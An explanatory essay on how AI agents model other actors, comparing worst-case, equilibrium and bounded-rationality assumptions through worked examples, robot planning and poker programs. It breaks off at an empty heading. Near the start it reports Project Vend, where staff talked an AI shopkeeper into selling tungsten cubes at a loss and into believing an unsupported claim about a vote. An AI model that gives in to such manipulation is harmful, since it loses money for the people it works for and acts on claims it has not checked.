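# How AI Agents Should Model the People and Other Agents Around Them: Worst-Case, Equilibrium and Bounded-Rationality Assumptions

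## The choice an agent faces, and one example in which the three assumptions disagree

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions, with little step-by-step direction from a person. Agents now drive cars, buy goods, negotiate prices and guard computer systems. In each job the result depends partly on what other actors do, and the agent usually has to act before it has seen much of them, so it starts from an assumption about how they will behave. It can assume that they will do whatever hurts it most, that they will do what is best for themselves, or that they will act as people do in experiments, with limited reasoning and mistakes. An agent may hold several of these assumptions at once and shift its confidence between them as evidence comes in.

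*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) defines a model of another agent as a function that takes in some of the history of an interaction and returns a prediction, such as the other agent's next action or goal. A designer can program such a function, or training can leave an agent behaving as if it had one. Either way, the agent has a *model of others*, the assumption it uses to predict what other actors will do.

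The AI shopkeeper in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) implicitly assumed that its customers meant well. Anthropic had a version of its Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office, and employees goaded it into selling goods, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. With newer models and better tools, the shop later did much better in honest dealings, but adversarial staff could still fool it. One of them persuaded it, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a certain name for the shop's AI "CEO". Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful led them to do business more like a friend who wants to be nice than like a trader.

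### Why other actors are not fixed surroundings

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates the difficulty with the example of a fugitive who has to cross a river by one of three bridges. One bridge is safe, rocks fall on another, and cobras live on the last. If the rocks kill 10% of those who cross and the cobras 20%, the fugitive can rank the bridges by these figures alone, because his reasoning does not affect the rocks or the cobras. The choice is harder if a pursuer with a gun is on the far bank. She will expect him at the safe bridge, so perhaps he should risk the rocks, but she can follow that reasoning as well as he can and wait for him there.

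Shopping agents are already in something like the fugitive's position. *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (CBS News, 2026) reports that millions of Americans have agents making purchases for them, while scammers use AI to build copies of real stores that the agents often cannot tell from the originals. *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (Marketplace, 2026) reports that some retailers accept the agents and others, including Amazon, block them. An agent that treated the web as a fixed list of shops and prices would be unprepared for both the fake stores and the blocking.

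Modeling other actors is harder when they learn too. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) describes each learner as facing a moving target. While the agent adapts to the others, they adapt to it, so what it learned last month may no longer hold. The agent cannot simply average out these changes as random noise because, as *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out, they come from the structured learning of the other actors.

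### Games, payoffs and equilibria

Game theorists call a situation a *game* when at least one actor has to anticipate how others will respond in order to do well. To describe a game, they list the players, the actions open to each, and a *payoff* for each player at every combination of actions. The payoff is a number for how good the player considers the outcome, based on everything the player cares about, not just money. A *strategy* is a plan for what the player will do in every position the game could reach. When everyone moves once, without seeing the others' moves, a strategy is just an action or a rule for randomising between actions.

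A *best response is* the action that gives a player the best outcome, given what the player expects the others to do. A *Nash equilibrium*, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others, so nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. An equilibrium can still leave every player worse off than another set of strategies would. In the prisoner's dilemma, the police offer each of two suspects a deal. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other gets ten years. If both confess, they get five years each, and if both stay silent, they get two years each. Confessing is the best response whatever the other suspect does, so both confess and serve five years, though they would have served only two if both had stayed silent.

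The prisoner's dilemma is a *general-sum* game, where both sides can gain or lose together. In a *zero-sum* game, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. The fugitive's flight is zero-sum if he cares only about escaping and his pursuer only about stopping him. Suppose there are no rocks or cobras. His best plan is to roll a die to pick the bridge, which gives him a two-thirds chance of escape wherever she waits. This is a *maximin* choice, meaning its worst possible outcome is the least bad, and the two-thirds is his *security level*, the payoff he can guarantee himself. Rolling the die is also his part of the Nash equilibrium. Maximin and equilibrium always agree in two-player zero-sum games, because an opponent who does the best she can for herself also does the player the most harm. Most games are general-sum, and in those the two can differ.

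An agent's *prior* is its model of the other actors before it has observed them. It is often a set of probabilities, such as the chance that a counterpart is friendly and the chance that it is careless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leonard Savage showed in 1954 how a theory of rational choice could work with such personal probabilities, and John Harsanyi showed in 1967 how to solve games between players who hold them.

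### A courier who may come in the morning or the afternoon

Suppose an AI agent manages deliveries for a small business, and a courier is due tomorrow. Coming in the morning is worth 9 to the courier and coming in the afternoon is worth 10, whatever the agent does. The agent has to commit tonight to one of three arrangements. It can rent a locker, which is worth 5 to the agent whenever the courier comes. It can staff only the afternoon, which is worth 6 if the courier comes then and nothing if the courier comes in the morning. Or it can staff mainly the morning and leave one person for the afternoon, which is worth 12 if the courier comes in the morning and 3 if the courier comes in the afternoon.

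| What the agent does | Courier comes in the morning | Courier comes in the afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Rents a locker | 5 | 5 |
| Staffs the afternoon only | 0 | 6 |
| Staffs mainly the morning | 12 | 3 |
| *Courier's own payoff, in every case* | *9* | *10* |

An agent that plans for the worst compares the smallest number in each row: 5 for the locker, 0 for afternoon staffing, and 3 for morning staffing. It rents the locker, and its security level is 5. Randomising would not help, because the best mixture of the two staffing plans guarantees only 4.8.

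If the agent assumes equilibrium play, it starts from the courier's payoffs instead. The courier gets 10 for coming in the afternoon and 9 otherwise, whatever the agent does, so the courier will come in the afternoon. The agent's best response is to staff the afternoon, for a payoff of 6. That pair of choices is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

The remaining assumption, *bounded rationality*, is that habit and limits on attention, time and computation make people's choices depart from the optimum in partly predictable ways. Here the courier loses only 1 by coming at the wrong time, and people make small mistakes more often than large ones. A *quantal response* model turns this tendency into probabilities. *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2020) sets out a version in which the chance of an action is proportional to *e* raised to the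 product of its payoff and a number called the precision. At zero precision the courier picks at random, and as the precision grows the chance of a mistake approaches zero. With a precision of 0.5, the morning has a weight of *e*^4.5, about 90, and the afternoon has a weight of *e*^5, about 148, so the courier comes in the morning about 38% of the time. Staffing mainly the morning then yields an average of 0.38 × 12 + 0.62 × 3, or about 6.4, compared with 5 for the locker and about 3.7 for staffing the afternoon.

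The agent's best choice depends on how likely the courier is to come in the morning. Morning staffing beats the locker if that chance is above two-ninths (about 22%), and afternoon staffing beats it if the chance is below one-sixth (about 17%). In the narrow range between these values, the locker is the best response to a courier who is slightly careless but has no ill will. So an onlooker who sees the agent rent a locker cannot be sure that the agent expects the worst.

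The agent's actual earnings depend on which courier turns up. A hostile courier comes whenever the agent is least ready, even if this leaves the courier worse off by 1.

| What the agent does, and the assumption behind it | Courier is hostile | Courier is optimal | Courier is error-prone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents a locker (worst case) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Staffs the afternoon only (equilibrium) | 0 | 6 | 3.7 |
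| Staffs mainly the morning (errors) | 3 | 3 | 6.4 |

In each column, the agent with the correct assumption earns the most. Renting the locker earns 1 less than the best choice if the courier is optimal and 1.4 less if the courier is error-prone. Staffing the afternoon earns 2.7 less than the best choice with an error-prone courier and 5 less with a hostile one. An agent that expects errors staffs the morning, which earns 2 less than the best choice with a hostile courier and 3 less with an optimal one.

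These invented numbers are not enough to show that the locker is the prudent choice, even though its losses are the smallest. If an early delivery were worth 15 instead of 12, the locker's loss with an error-prone courier would rise from 1.4 to about 2.5. The choice also depends on how often each kind of courier appears. If one courier in a thousand is hostile and the rest are optimal, an agent that always rents the locker gives up 999 over a thousand deliveries to save 5. But the share of hostile actors may grow once people learn that an agent is easy to fool.

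An agent with a wrong model of others can fail in three ways. It is *overcautious* if it gives up value to guard against behaviour that the actors around it are very unlikely to show. It is *exploited* if someone who knows or guesses its strategy takes more from it than equilibrium play would have allowed. It is *socially corrosive* if it leaves people less cooperative, honest or trusting than they would have been without it.

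The courier example captures overcaution well but exploitation only in part. The hostile courier accepts a loss to do harm, which is closer to spite, whereas the employees who bought tungsten cubes below cost came out ahead. The example doesn't show corrosion, because the courier's payoffs do not depend on the agent and the game ends after one delivery. An example of corrosion needs people who react to being suspected. Thomas Hobbes described the mechanism in the seventeenth century, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it with two neighbours who agree to help build each other's houses. If one suspects that the other might cheat, he has reason to guard himself and perhaps to strike first. The other can foresee this, and so has reason to strike sooner. A little doubt on either side is enough to start this reasoning, even if neither neighbour is wicked.

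### Mistakes and unselfish aims

People depart from selfish optimal play for at least two reasons: they make mistakes, and they care about things other than their own gain. The two can look identical from outside, but game theory treats them differently. It includes unselfish aims in the payoffs, so someone who gives up money to help a stranger may be playing optimally given what she values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even two saints who care only about feeding starving children can face a prisoner's dilemma if each wants to feed the children of a different city. Mistakes leave the payoffs unchanged but affect how a player gets from them to an action. The economist Reinhard Selten used the term "trembling hand" for cases where a player intends one move and makes another by accident.

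For the agent awaiting its courier the difference is worth a good deal. A courier who comes in the morning by mistake will do so about 38% of the time however the agent arranges its staff. Now imagine a considerate courier, who counts each unit of the agent's payoff as slightly more than a ninth of a unit of the courier's own. This courier comes in the morning if the agent has announced that it will staff the morning, and in the afternoon if it has announced the afternoon. The agent can then earn 12 every time, twice the equilibrium payoff, just by making its plans known. A reminder that afternoons pay better would correct the careless courier and leave the considerate one unmoved. (Hostility is also an aim. The hostile courier puts a negative weight on the agent's payoff, and need not be making any mistake.)

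Experimenters have tried for decades to separate the two causes, mostly with public-goods games. Each member of a group can keep some money or put it into a common pot, which the experimenter enlarges and divides equally. A contribution raises the group's total but returns less to the contributor than it cost, so a selfish player who understands the rules gives nothing, yet many people give something. Houser and Kurzban, in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, note that researchers generally attribute this either to confusion about the incentives or to social motives such as altruism and reciprocity. Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, made the first systematic attempt to tell them apart, and found that about half of cooperation came from people who understood free-riding and chose to cooperate anyway.

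Researchers still disagree about the proportions. Wang and colleagues reported in 2024 that only 2.5% to 4% of their players misunderstood the game after a compulsory quiz. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, reply that in one of the two studies 74% of the players passed the quiz but still answered wrongly when asked whether the most profitable contribution in a round depends on what the others contribute (it does not). *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* attributes most apparent altruism to confused, self-interested players. In its experiments, contributions fell fastest when players could see their own earnings, and most players showed confusion about the payoffs when their groupmates were computers.

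However, *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* reports an experiment in which explicitly telling some players which strategies maximise their own income and the group's made no statistically significant difference to what they gave. This is evidence against the view that confusion explains most contributions, but it is weaker evidence if, as the 74% figure suggests, people can read a correct explanation and still misunderstand the game.

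Both causes may well operate in the same person. Goeree et al. (2002) list altruism, reciprocity and some confusion as plausible factors behind the same laboratory data. An agent that has seen someone make a single generous move can hardly tell whether it was a mistake or kindness. If it was a mistake, the agent should expect fewer such moves as the person gains experience. If it was kindness, the person may keep making such moves as long as they benefit the agent.

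## The case for planning against the worst case

An agent that plans for the worst is guaranteed at least its security level whatever the other actor's motives are, so it does not need to tell mistakes from kindness. *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games* (Christie and Losey, 2025) makes this argument for robots that work near people. People will sooner or later do something the robot did not predict, but a plan that is safe against the most damaging thing they could do is also safe against everything else they could do. The robot can make such a plan without data on what people usually do, as long as it knows what they are able to do.

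### The minimax theorem

The theory goes back to John von Neumann's *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* (1928), a paper on parlour games. The agent's payoff is *U*(*x*, *y*) when it uses strategy *x* and the other actor uses strategy *y*. To find its maximin choice, the agent works out the smallest payoff each *x* could give across all *y*, then picks the *x* for which this smallest payoff is largest.

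Forgó (2004), in *John von Neumann's Contribution to Modern Game Theory*, works through the example of a penalty kick in soccer. The table shows how many goals a kicker scores in ten attempts, using invented but plausible numbers.

| | Keeper goes right | Keeper stays in the middle | Keeper goes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kicker aims right | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Kicker aims for the middle | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Kicker aims left | 9 | 8 | 5 |

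A kicker who always aims at the same spot can count on only 5 goals, because the keeper will learn the habit. A keeper who always does the same thing does best by staying in the middle, which limits the kicker to 8. Between 5 and 8, the result depends on which player better predicts the other. Both can remove this gap by randomising. If the kicker aims right 42% of the time, left 42% and for the middle the rest of the time, the average is about 7.2 goals wherever the keeper goes. A keeper who randomises in the same proportions concedes an average of about 7.2 wherever the kicker aims.

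Von Neumann proved that the gap closes in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions, as long as both players can randomise:

max over *x* of min over *y* of *U*(*x*, *y*) = min over *y* of max over *x* of *U*(*x*, *y*)

The left side is the most that one player can guarantee, and the right side is the least that the other can hold that player to. The French mathematician Émile Borel had tried to prove that the two are equal and had come to doubt it. Because they are equal, the kicker loses nothing by announcing the proportions in advance, provided the keeper cannot see where each shot is going. The equality also means that maximin and equilibrium agree in these games, because when both players use their maximin strategies, each already gets the most that the other's strategy allows.

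The proof assumes that one side's gain is the other's loss. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where this is false. A self-driving car approaches a father and daughter who want to cross the road. The car can keep its speed, slow down or stop, and the family can wait or cross. In one Nash equilibrium the car keeps going and the family waits, and in another the car stops and the family crosses. There is also a randomised equilibrium. A collision at full speed lowers the car's payoff by 50 and the family's by 100, so under maximin the car stops and the family waits. Each stays put to guard against a collision that the other also wants to avoid.

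Two cautious people can avoid deadlock. Lanzetti and colleagues also consider two people who each decide whether to pay for a public good, when one contribution is enough to provide it. Contributing guarantees a payoff of 0.6, while holding back yields 1 if the other person contributes and 0 otherwise, so the maximin choice is to contribute.

### Regret and sets of probabilities

The statistician Abraham Wald extended the approach to decisions where the unknown is a fact about the world and there may be no opponent. His *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) covers rules that minimise the maximum risk. The agent awaiting its courier still rents the locker if it treats the arrival time as such a fact.

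*Minimax and the value of information* (Sadler, 2015) recounts Leonard Savage's objection that someone who follows this rule may choose to ignore even extensive information. Suppose the agent has a log of the courier's last hundred visits, all in the morning. The courier could still come in the afternoon, so the log doesn't change the worst case for any arrangement, and the agent has no reason to read it.

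Savage suggested minimising the largest *regret* instead. Regret is how much less an action earns than the best action would have earned against the same behaviour. If the courier comes in the morning, the best arrangement earns 12 and renting the locker earns 5, so an agent that rented the locker has a regret of 7.

| What the agent does | Regret if the courier comes in the morning | Regret if the courier comes in the afternoon | Largest regret |
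|---|---|---|---|
| Rents a locker | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Staffs the afternoon only | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Staffs mainly the morning | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Minimax regret therefore selects morning staffing. This is also what an agent would do if it expected the courier to make errors, but here the agent needs no estimate of how often they happen. (By renting the locker one time in three and staffing the morning otherwise, it could cut its largest average regret to about 2.3.)

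Oddly, under this rule an option the agent rejects can change its choice among the others. Suppose someone offers it a fourth arrangement, worth 11 if the courier comes in the afternoon and nothing if the courier comes in the morning. The largest regret from morning staffing rises to 8, while the locker's stays at 7. The agent turns down the new offer but switches from morning staffing to the locker. The rule may also be open to Savage's own objection. Sadler notes that Parmigiani suggested this in 1992, and in the original courier example the agent would keep staffing the morning even with a log full of afternoon visits.

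In 1989, the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler published *maxmin expected utility*, a rule that uses likelihoods without settling on a single probability distribution. The decision maker holds a set of distributions, calculates each action's expected payoff under every one, and judges the action by the lowest result. The rule is equivalent to maximin if the set contains every possible distribution, and to ordinary expected payoff if it contains only one.

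Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if following this rule. The most distinctive condition is uncertainty aversion, which requires someone who is indifferent between two gambles to like a mixture of them at least as much as either one. Mixing can help because one gamble may do well where the other does badly.

If the agent puts the chance of a morning visit between 30% and 50%, it staffs the morning, which earns at least 5.7 on average, against 5 for the locker and at least 3 for afternoon staffing. If the range is 12% to 74%, the lowest average for morning staffing falls to about 4.1, so the agent rents the locker. In the terms of *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, the first choice is "objectively" rational because morning staffing is better under every probability in the range. The second is only "subjectively" rational because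 the ranking depends on which probability is right, and the agent prefers the locker for its higher minimum.

A designer still has to decide which probabilities belong in the set. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem doesn't help, because it derives the set from the preferences of someone who already has such a set.

### A robot that plans against a bounded adversary

Engineers face the same decision when they set limits on what a robot should expect a person to do. Christie and Losey's main example is a drone that flies around a room where someone is working. It starts with a plan for its task and a prediction of where the person will walk. At each moment, their actions together determine where both will be next. A cost function adds up penalties over the whole flight, such as those for being far from the goal or too close to the person. The drone minimises the total cost and plans as if the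 person were trying to maximise it. This makes the planning problem a zero-sum game, although the real person is only trying to work.

The drone's worst-case cost depends on who commits first. If the imagined person does, the drone can respond to a known path, and its cost is what Christie and Losey call the lower value of the game. The upper value is the drone's cost when it commits first and the person can respond to its entire plan. Randomising made the two values equal in the penalty game, but the drone commits to one definite flight path, and with realistic movements and costs the values can differ. To guarantee a limit on its cost, the drone therefore has to plan for the upper value.

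Finding that plan exactly takes too long (more than an hour in a simple driving simulation). Christie and Losey's method therefore starts with a simplified problem, in which movement is linear and costs are quadratic, because a computer can solve it quickly. It then improves on that solution by trial and error. An inner loop randomly changes the imagined person's path and keeps changes that raise the cost, while an outer loop randomly changes the drone's plan and keeps changes that lower it. Both loops sometimes keep a change that has the opposite effect, so that the search doesn't get stuck. The search has to end after a limited time, so it can miss the most damaging path, and the guarantee is only approximate.

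The last step is to restrict the adversary. If the imagined person can do anything at any time, the drone has to keep moving away and cannot do its job. So the designer picks a number, λ, and the search considers only paths whose squared distance from the predicted path is at most λ. When λ is near zero, the drone plans almost entirely around the predicted path, and when λ is very large, it again plans for almost any movement. In simulations with one to ten people, raising λ reduced collisions but made the robot's routes longer.

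Christie and Losey also had 24 people build a Lego tower while a drone circled the room. With the new method, the drone came within half a metre of them significantly less often than with an older method, while completing about as many laps, and participants rated it as safer. Both methods plan by solving a game between robot and human, but the older one uses a cruder approximation. The experiment is good evidence that the new solver is better, but it did not compare planning for a hostile person with predicting an ordinary one.

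### When the case is strongest

Averages are a good guide when gains on most occasions can make up for losses on a few, as they can for a shop but not after a fatal collision. When the possible harm is that large, caution may be the better choice even on average. In the road-crossing game, the car does best by keeping its speed if families always wait, but Lanzetti and colleagues find that slowing down is better on average once just 3% of them cross.

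The case is also strong when an adversary can study the agent before acting. A scammer can try a hundred fake stores on a shopping agent and keep the one that works. The tactic that harms the agent most may be very rare among ordinary sellers, but this scammer will use it, so its frequency in past records is a poor guide to the danger.

Finally, an agent may have no usable data, perhaps because it or its counterparts are new. It can still work out its security level from its own payoffs and the actions open to each side. An equilibrium planner would also need the others' payoffs, and a planner that allows for human error would need some estimate of how people err.

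### Which behaviours to guard against

A worst-case plan is safe only against the behaviours that the designer included. The locker guarantees 5 if the courier is sure to come at some point, but not if the courier might never come or might jam the lock. Including every conceivable behaviour doesn't solve this, because every action might then have an intolerable worst case.

Lanzetti and colleagues show that the outcome depends heavily on the size of the set. In the road-crossing game, they have each side start from what it expects the other to do and guard against the worst strategy within a certain distance, measured as the share of probability that the other side might shift to a different action. At a distance of zero, the results are the Nash equilibria. Between 0.11 and 0.65, the only stable outcome is that the car slows down and the family waits, which seems the most sensible result,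 though neither Nash equilibrium nor maximin produces it. From 0.66 upwards, the deadlock returns. *Strategically Robust Aggregative Games* (2026) extends the idea to games in which each player responds to the combined behaviour of many others, where a larger set also moves play from equilibrium towards maximin.

A worst-case planner ignores how likely each behavior in its set is. A drone that allows for two paths guards equally against the one a person takes every day and the one a person takes once in a million walks. Using a set of probabilities reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the agent then gives full weight to the most pessimistic probability in the set, however weak the evidence for it.

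A further objection is that in general-sum games, people rarely gain by hurting the agent. In the version of the stag hunt in Acar and Meir's *Distance-based Equilibria in Normal-Form Games* (2020), two hunters get 5 each if both hunt the stag. A hunter who goes for a hare gets 3 if the other hunts the stag and 1 otherwise, and a hunter left alone with the stag gets −1. Maximin selects the hare because it guarantees at least 1. But if the agent hunts the stag, a partner who deserts it gets 3 instead of 5. An agent that expects its partner to cooperate, and guards only against some limited chance of desertion, should hunt the stag unless that chance exceeds one half.

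*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) shows that training with a worst-case partner can ruin an agent's learning. In a game where two partners score by collecting coins of the same colour, an agent was trained alongside an adversary whose only aim was to lower the agent's score. The adversary stopped collecting coins, so the agent scored zero whatever it did and learned nothing.

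Their remedy is to allow only partner behaviour that would be a best response to some possible partner. This rules out pure sabotage but keeps sensible partners who are hard to work with. With this restriction, the agent scored 0.65 in training, and 0.72 and 0.88 against two kinds of adversary under the same rule. An agent trained by self-play, with copies of itself as partners, scored 0.98 in training, and 0.16 and 0.96 against the same adversaries. Planning for the restricted worst case gave much better protection against the first adversary, but lower scores in training and against the second.

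Defenders of worst-case planning can accept most of these criticisms and reply that the designer should choose the set from evidence. In the courier example, if the courier came in the morning on 4 of the last 10 visits, a standard 95% confidence interval for the chance of a morning visit runs from about 12% to 74%, and the agent rents the locker. If the courier came in the morning on 40 of the last 100 visits, the interval narrows to about 30% to 50%, and the agent staffs the morning. The agent becomes less cautious as data accumulate, which also answers Savage's complaint that worst-case planning ignores information.

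I think this reply is right, but it gives up part of the original claim, because the agent now needs data about people. The reply also depends on having a reasonable prediction at the centre of the set. Even with the safety margin, Christie and Losey's robot generally collided more often with a simulated person when it had the wrong model of them, for example when it expected the person to avoid it but they followed it instead. And records of honest couriers are little help in predicting a hostile newcomer, who can look for behaviour that the set leaves out.

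## The case for assuming that others play an equilibrium

An agent that assumes equilibrium play predicts what others will do from each side's possible actions and payoffs. It needs no records of how people have behaved and, unlike a worst-case planner, doesn't need someone to choose which behaviours it should guard against.

The main argument for predicting equilibrium play is that the prediction stays correct once everyone knows it. In the penalty kick example, if a newspaper announces that the kicker will aim right and the keeper will go right, a kicker who believes this will aim left, scoring 9 goals in ten attempts instead of 5, and the forecast fails. Any forecast outside equilibrium can fail the same way, because at least one person who believes it can gain by doing something else. If the newspaper announces the equilibrium proportions instead, neither player can gain by departing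 from them. This matters for an agent with millions of users, who will learn what it expects of them and respond.

The argument assumes that people respond to forecasts without error. If they make mistakes, but make worse ones less often, as the careless courier does, the forecast that stays correct is a *quantal response equilibrium*. Wright and Leyton-Brown define this as a set of strategies in which each player's error-prone choices are a quantal response to the others'. To find one, the agent must estimate how precisely people choose, which it doesn't have to do to find a Nash equilibrium.

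In two-player zero-sum games, the assumption is also safe. Brown and Sandholm (2019) point out that an agent playing its part of an equilibrium will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does, as long as the rules favour neither side or the players swap sides. If the opponent doesn't play the equilibrium, the agent's prediction is wrong, but on average it still does at least as well as it expected.

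### What the players would have to know

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, looked for the least that players must know for equilibrium to follow. They call players rational if they maximise their expected payoffs given their beliefs. If rational players know their own payoffs and what the others will do, their choices form an equilibrium by definition. This result is little help to an agent that is still trying to predict the others' choices.

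Their theorem for two players replaces knowledge of actions with knowledge of *conjectures*, the probabilities that each player assigns to the other's actions. If each player knows both sets of payoffs, knows the other's conjecture, and knows that the other is rational, then the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. Suppose a woman buying a car thinks the salesman may hold firm on the price. She knows that he is rational, so holding firm must be a best response to what he expects of her. The same is true of every other action that either of them thinks the other might take.

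These conditions are hard for a real buyer and salesman to meet. She has to know the lowest price he would accept, and he has to know the highest price she would pay, which is the information hagglers try hardest to hide. Each must also be certain that the other won't make a mistake, because "know" here means assigning a probability of 1. Aumann and Brandenburger use the car sale to show that people could meet even the condition on conjectures, which sounds the least realistic. The salesman has statistics on how customers bargain, and the buyer may have seen them too.

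With three or more players, the theorem also requires a *common prior*, meaning that the players' beliefs differ only because they have received different information. The conjectures must also be *common knowledge*, which means that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. In one of the paper's examples, Rowena and Colin each show heads or tails, and she wins if they match. Matt can take a guaranteed 2, or a bet that pays 3 if they match and nothing otherwise. In equilibrium they match half the time, so the bet is worth 1.5 and Matt declines it. If Matt instead thinks that they will match three times in four, while still agreeing that each of them is equally likely to show heads or tails, he values the bet at 2.25 and takes it. All three can be rational and know everything about one another's beliefs, but they are not in equilibrium, because Matt's belief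 about the pair doesn't come from a prior that the others share.

Aumann and Brandenburger show that their result can fail if any one of its conditions is dropped. However, the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so players who know very little may still reach an equilibrium, for example by trial and error.

### Regret matching and self-play

*Regret matching* is a simple rule for learning from past rounds. After each round, a player works out how much more each other action would have earned against what the opponent did. This difference is called the action's regret. The player adds up each action's regrets across rounds and chooses the next action with probabilities proportional to the positive totals. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) illustrates the rule with rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. In the first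 round, the player shows rock and the opponent shows paper.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff against the opponent's paper | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Regret for not having played it | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Chance of playing it next | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Suppose the player then plays scissors and loses to rock. That round adds a regret of 1 for rock and 2 for paper, so the totals become 1 for rock, 3 for paper and 2 for scissors, and the next probabilities are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

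An opponent who knows the rule can do the same calculations and exploit any bias they reveal. Programs therefore use regret matching in self-play before the real match, with both copies following the rule, and then play the average of all the strategies they used. In a two-player zero-sum game, this average approaches a Nash equilibrium because, after many rounds, each copy's average regret is below some small number ε. This means no fixed action would have earned it more than ε extra per round. Since one copy's gain is the other's loss, neither can gain more than 2ε by switching from its average strategy while the other keeps to its own.

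A hand of poker involves a sequence of decisions, so poker programs use *counterfactual regret minimisation*, which keeps a separate tally for each decision point. Brown and Sandholm used a version of it for Pluribus, a program for six-player poker. Pluribus played simulated hands against copies of itself. After each hand, it calculated how one player's alternative decisions would have turned out, which it could do because it had access to every copy's strategy. It treated similar hands as identical to keep the number of tallies manageable. Computing the basic strategy took eight days on one server and cost about $144.

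### Poker and the games that followed

In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (2015), Bowling, Burch and colleagues reported that they had essentially solved two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. According to the University of Alberta's *poker playing program knows when to fold em* (2015), "essentially" means that someone could play the most damaging strategy possible against the program without a mistake, at 200 hands an hour, twelve hours a day for 70 years, and still not be sure of being ahead.

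In 2017, the program Libratus beat champion players at two-player poker with unrestricted bets. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), it won partly with aggressive "overbets" that were not then part of top-level play. Carnegie Mellon University reports that in 2019 another program, Pluribus, came out ahead over 10,000 hands against 13 professionals, five at a time, who had each won more than $1 million at poker. Brown and Sandholm note that the earlier superhuman programs for two-player games, including checkers, chess and Go, all approximated an equilibrium strategy rather than looking for the opponent's weaknesses. Methods that do look for weaknesses needed too many hands to be competitive outside small games.

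Self-play has since produced programs that beat the best human players at games with far more hidden information than poker. In the board game Stratego, players conceal the identity of their pieces, and there are more than 10^33 possible arrangements. Simple self-play tends to cycle between strategies in such games, as if switching from rock to paper to scissors. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, damped these cycles by matching the size of each learning step to the strength of a stabilising term. Their program, Ataraxos, cost a few thousand dollars to train. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, by 15 games to 1 with 4 draws. Niemeijer knew that its strategy would not adapt to him, and he had three weeks to search for weaknesses. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io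 Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for a real-time strategy game in a week on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

General-purpose language models still played poker worse than specialist programs in early 2026. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, tested them against a near-equilibrium program from the poker-training company GTO Wizard. The best model lost 16 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per hundred hands. A strong professional wins about 5 from ordinary opponents, and a player who always folds lost about 65 to the program. Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *PokerSkill*, gave newer models a library of rules written by expert players, and the best result improved to a loss of 5.7.

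Provost and colleagues also explain which mistakes an equilibrium player profits from. Some actions lose money against a perfect opponent, and an equilibrium player wins that money without adjusting to the other player. Other mistakes are reasonable actions used too often or too rarely, and these lose nothing unless the opponent adjusts. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays rock breaks even against an equilibrium player, who keeps randomising. Poker players evidently want the extra money they could win by adjusting. Pitt (2026), in *GTO Wizard Launches Major Updates to its PLO Solver*, describes a feature that lets users enter their opponents' mistakes and train to exploit them.

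### Correlated equilibrium

Poker has known payoffs and, with two players, is purely competitive. In general-sum games, regret matching may not lead to a Nash equilibrium, but it can lead to something related. Neller and Lanctot use the example of Monica, who wants to see a film, and Gary, who wants to watch football. Going to the film together is worth 2 to her and 1 to him, going to the football together is worth 1 to her and 2 to him, and going separately is worth nothing to either. The game has three Nash equilibria: both go to the film, both go to the football, or each picks their own favourite two-thirds of the time. In the last case they often miss each other, and their average payoff is only two-thirds each.

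They could toss a coin instead, and go to the film on heads and the football on tails. Neither gains by ignoring the coin if the other follows it, and each averages 1.5. This is a *correlated equilibrium*, which Aumann introduced in 1974. In general, a referee draws a combination of actions from known probabilities and privately tells each player their own part. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if following the instruction is always a best response when the others follow theirs. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' instructions are drawn independently.

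Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, proved that players can reach correlated equilibrium without a referee. Their version of regret matching uses more specific regrets, such as how much a player would have gained by playing paper every time she played rock. If everyone follows it, the frequencies of the different combinations of actions approach the set of correlated equilibria. The players coordinate through the history they have all seen instead of through a coin toss. The frequencies may keep moving within the set without settling on one point, and they aren't guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium.

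Each player needs to know only their own payoffs and what everyone has done so far. Nobody has to know what anyone else wants or believes, which removes the most demanding of Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions. This is less helpful for choosing a prior, because an agent that has just met a stranger has no shared history to learn from.

### Too many equilibria

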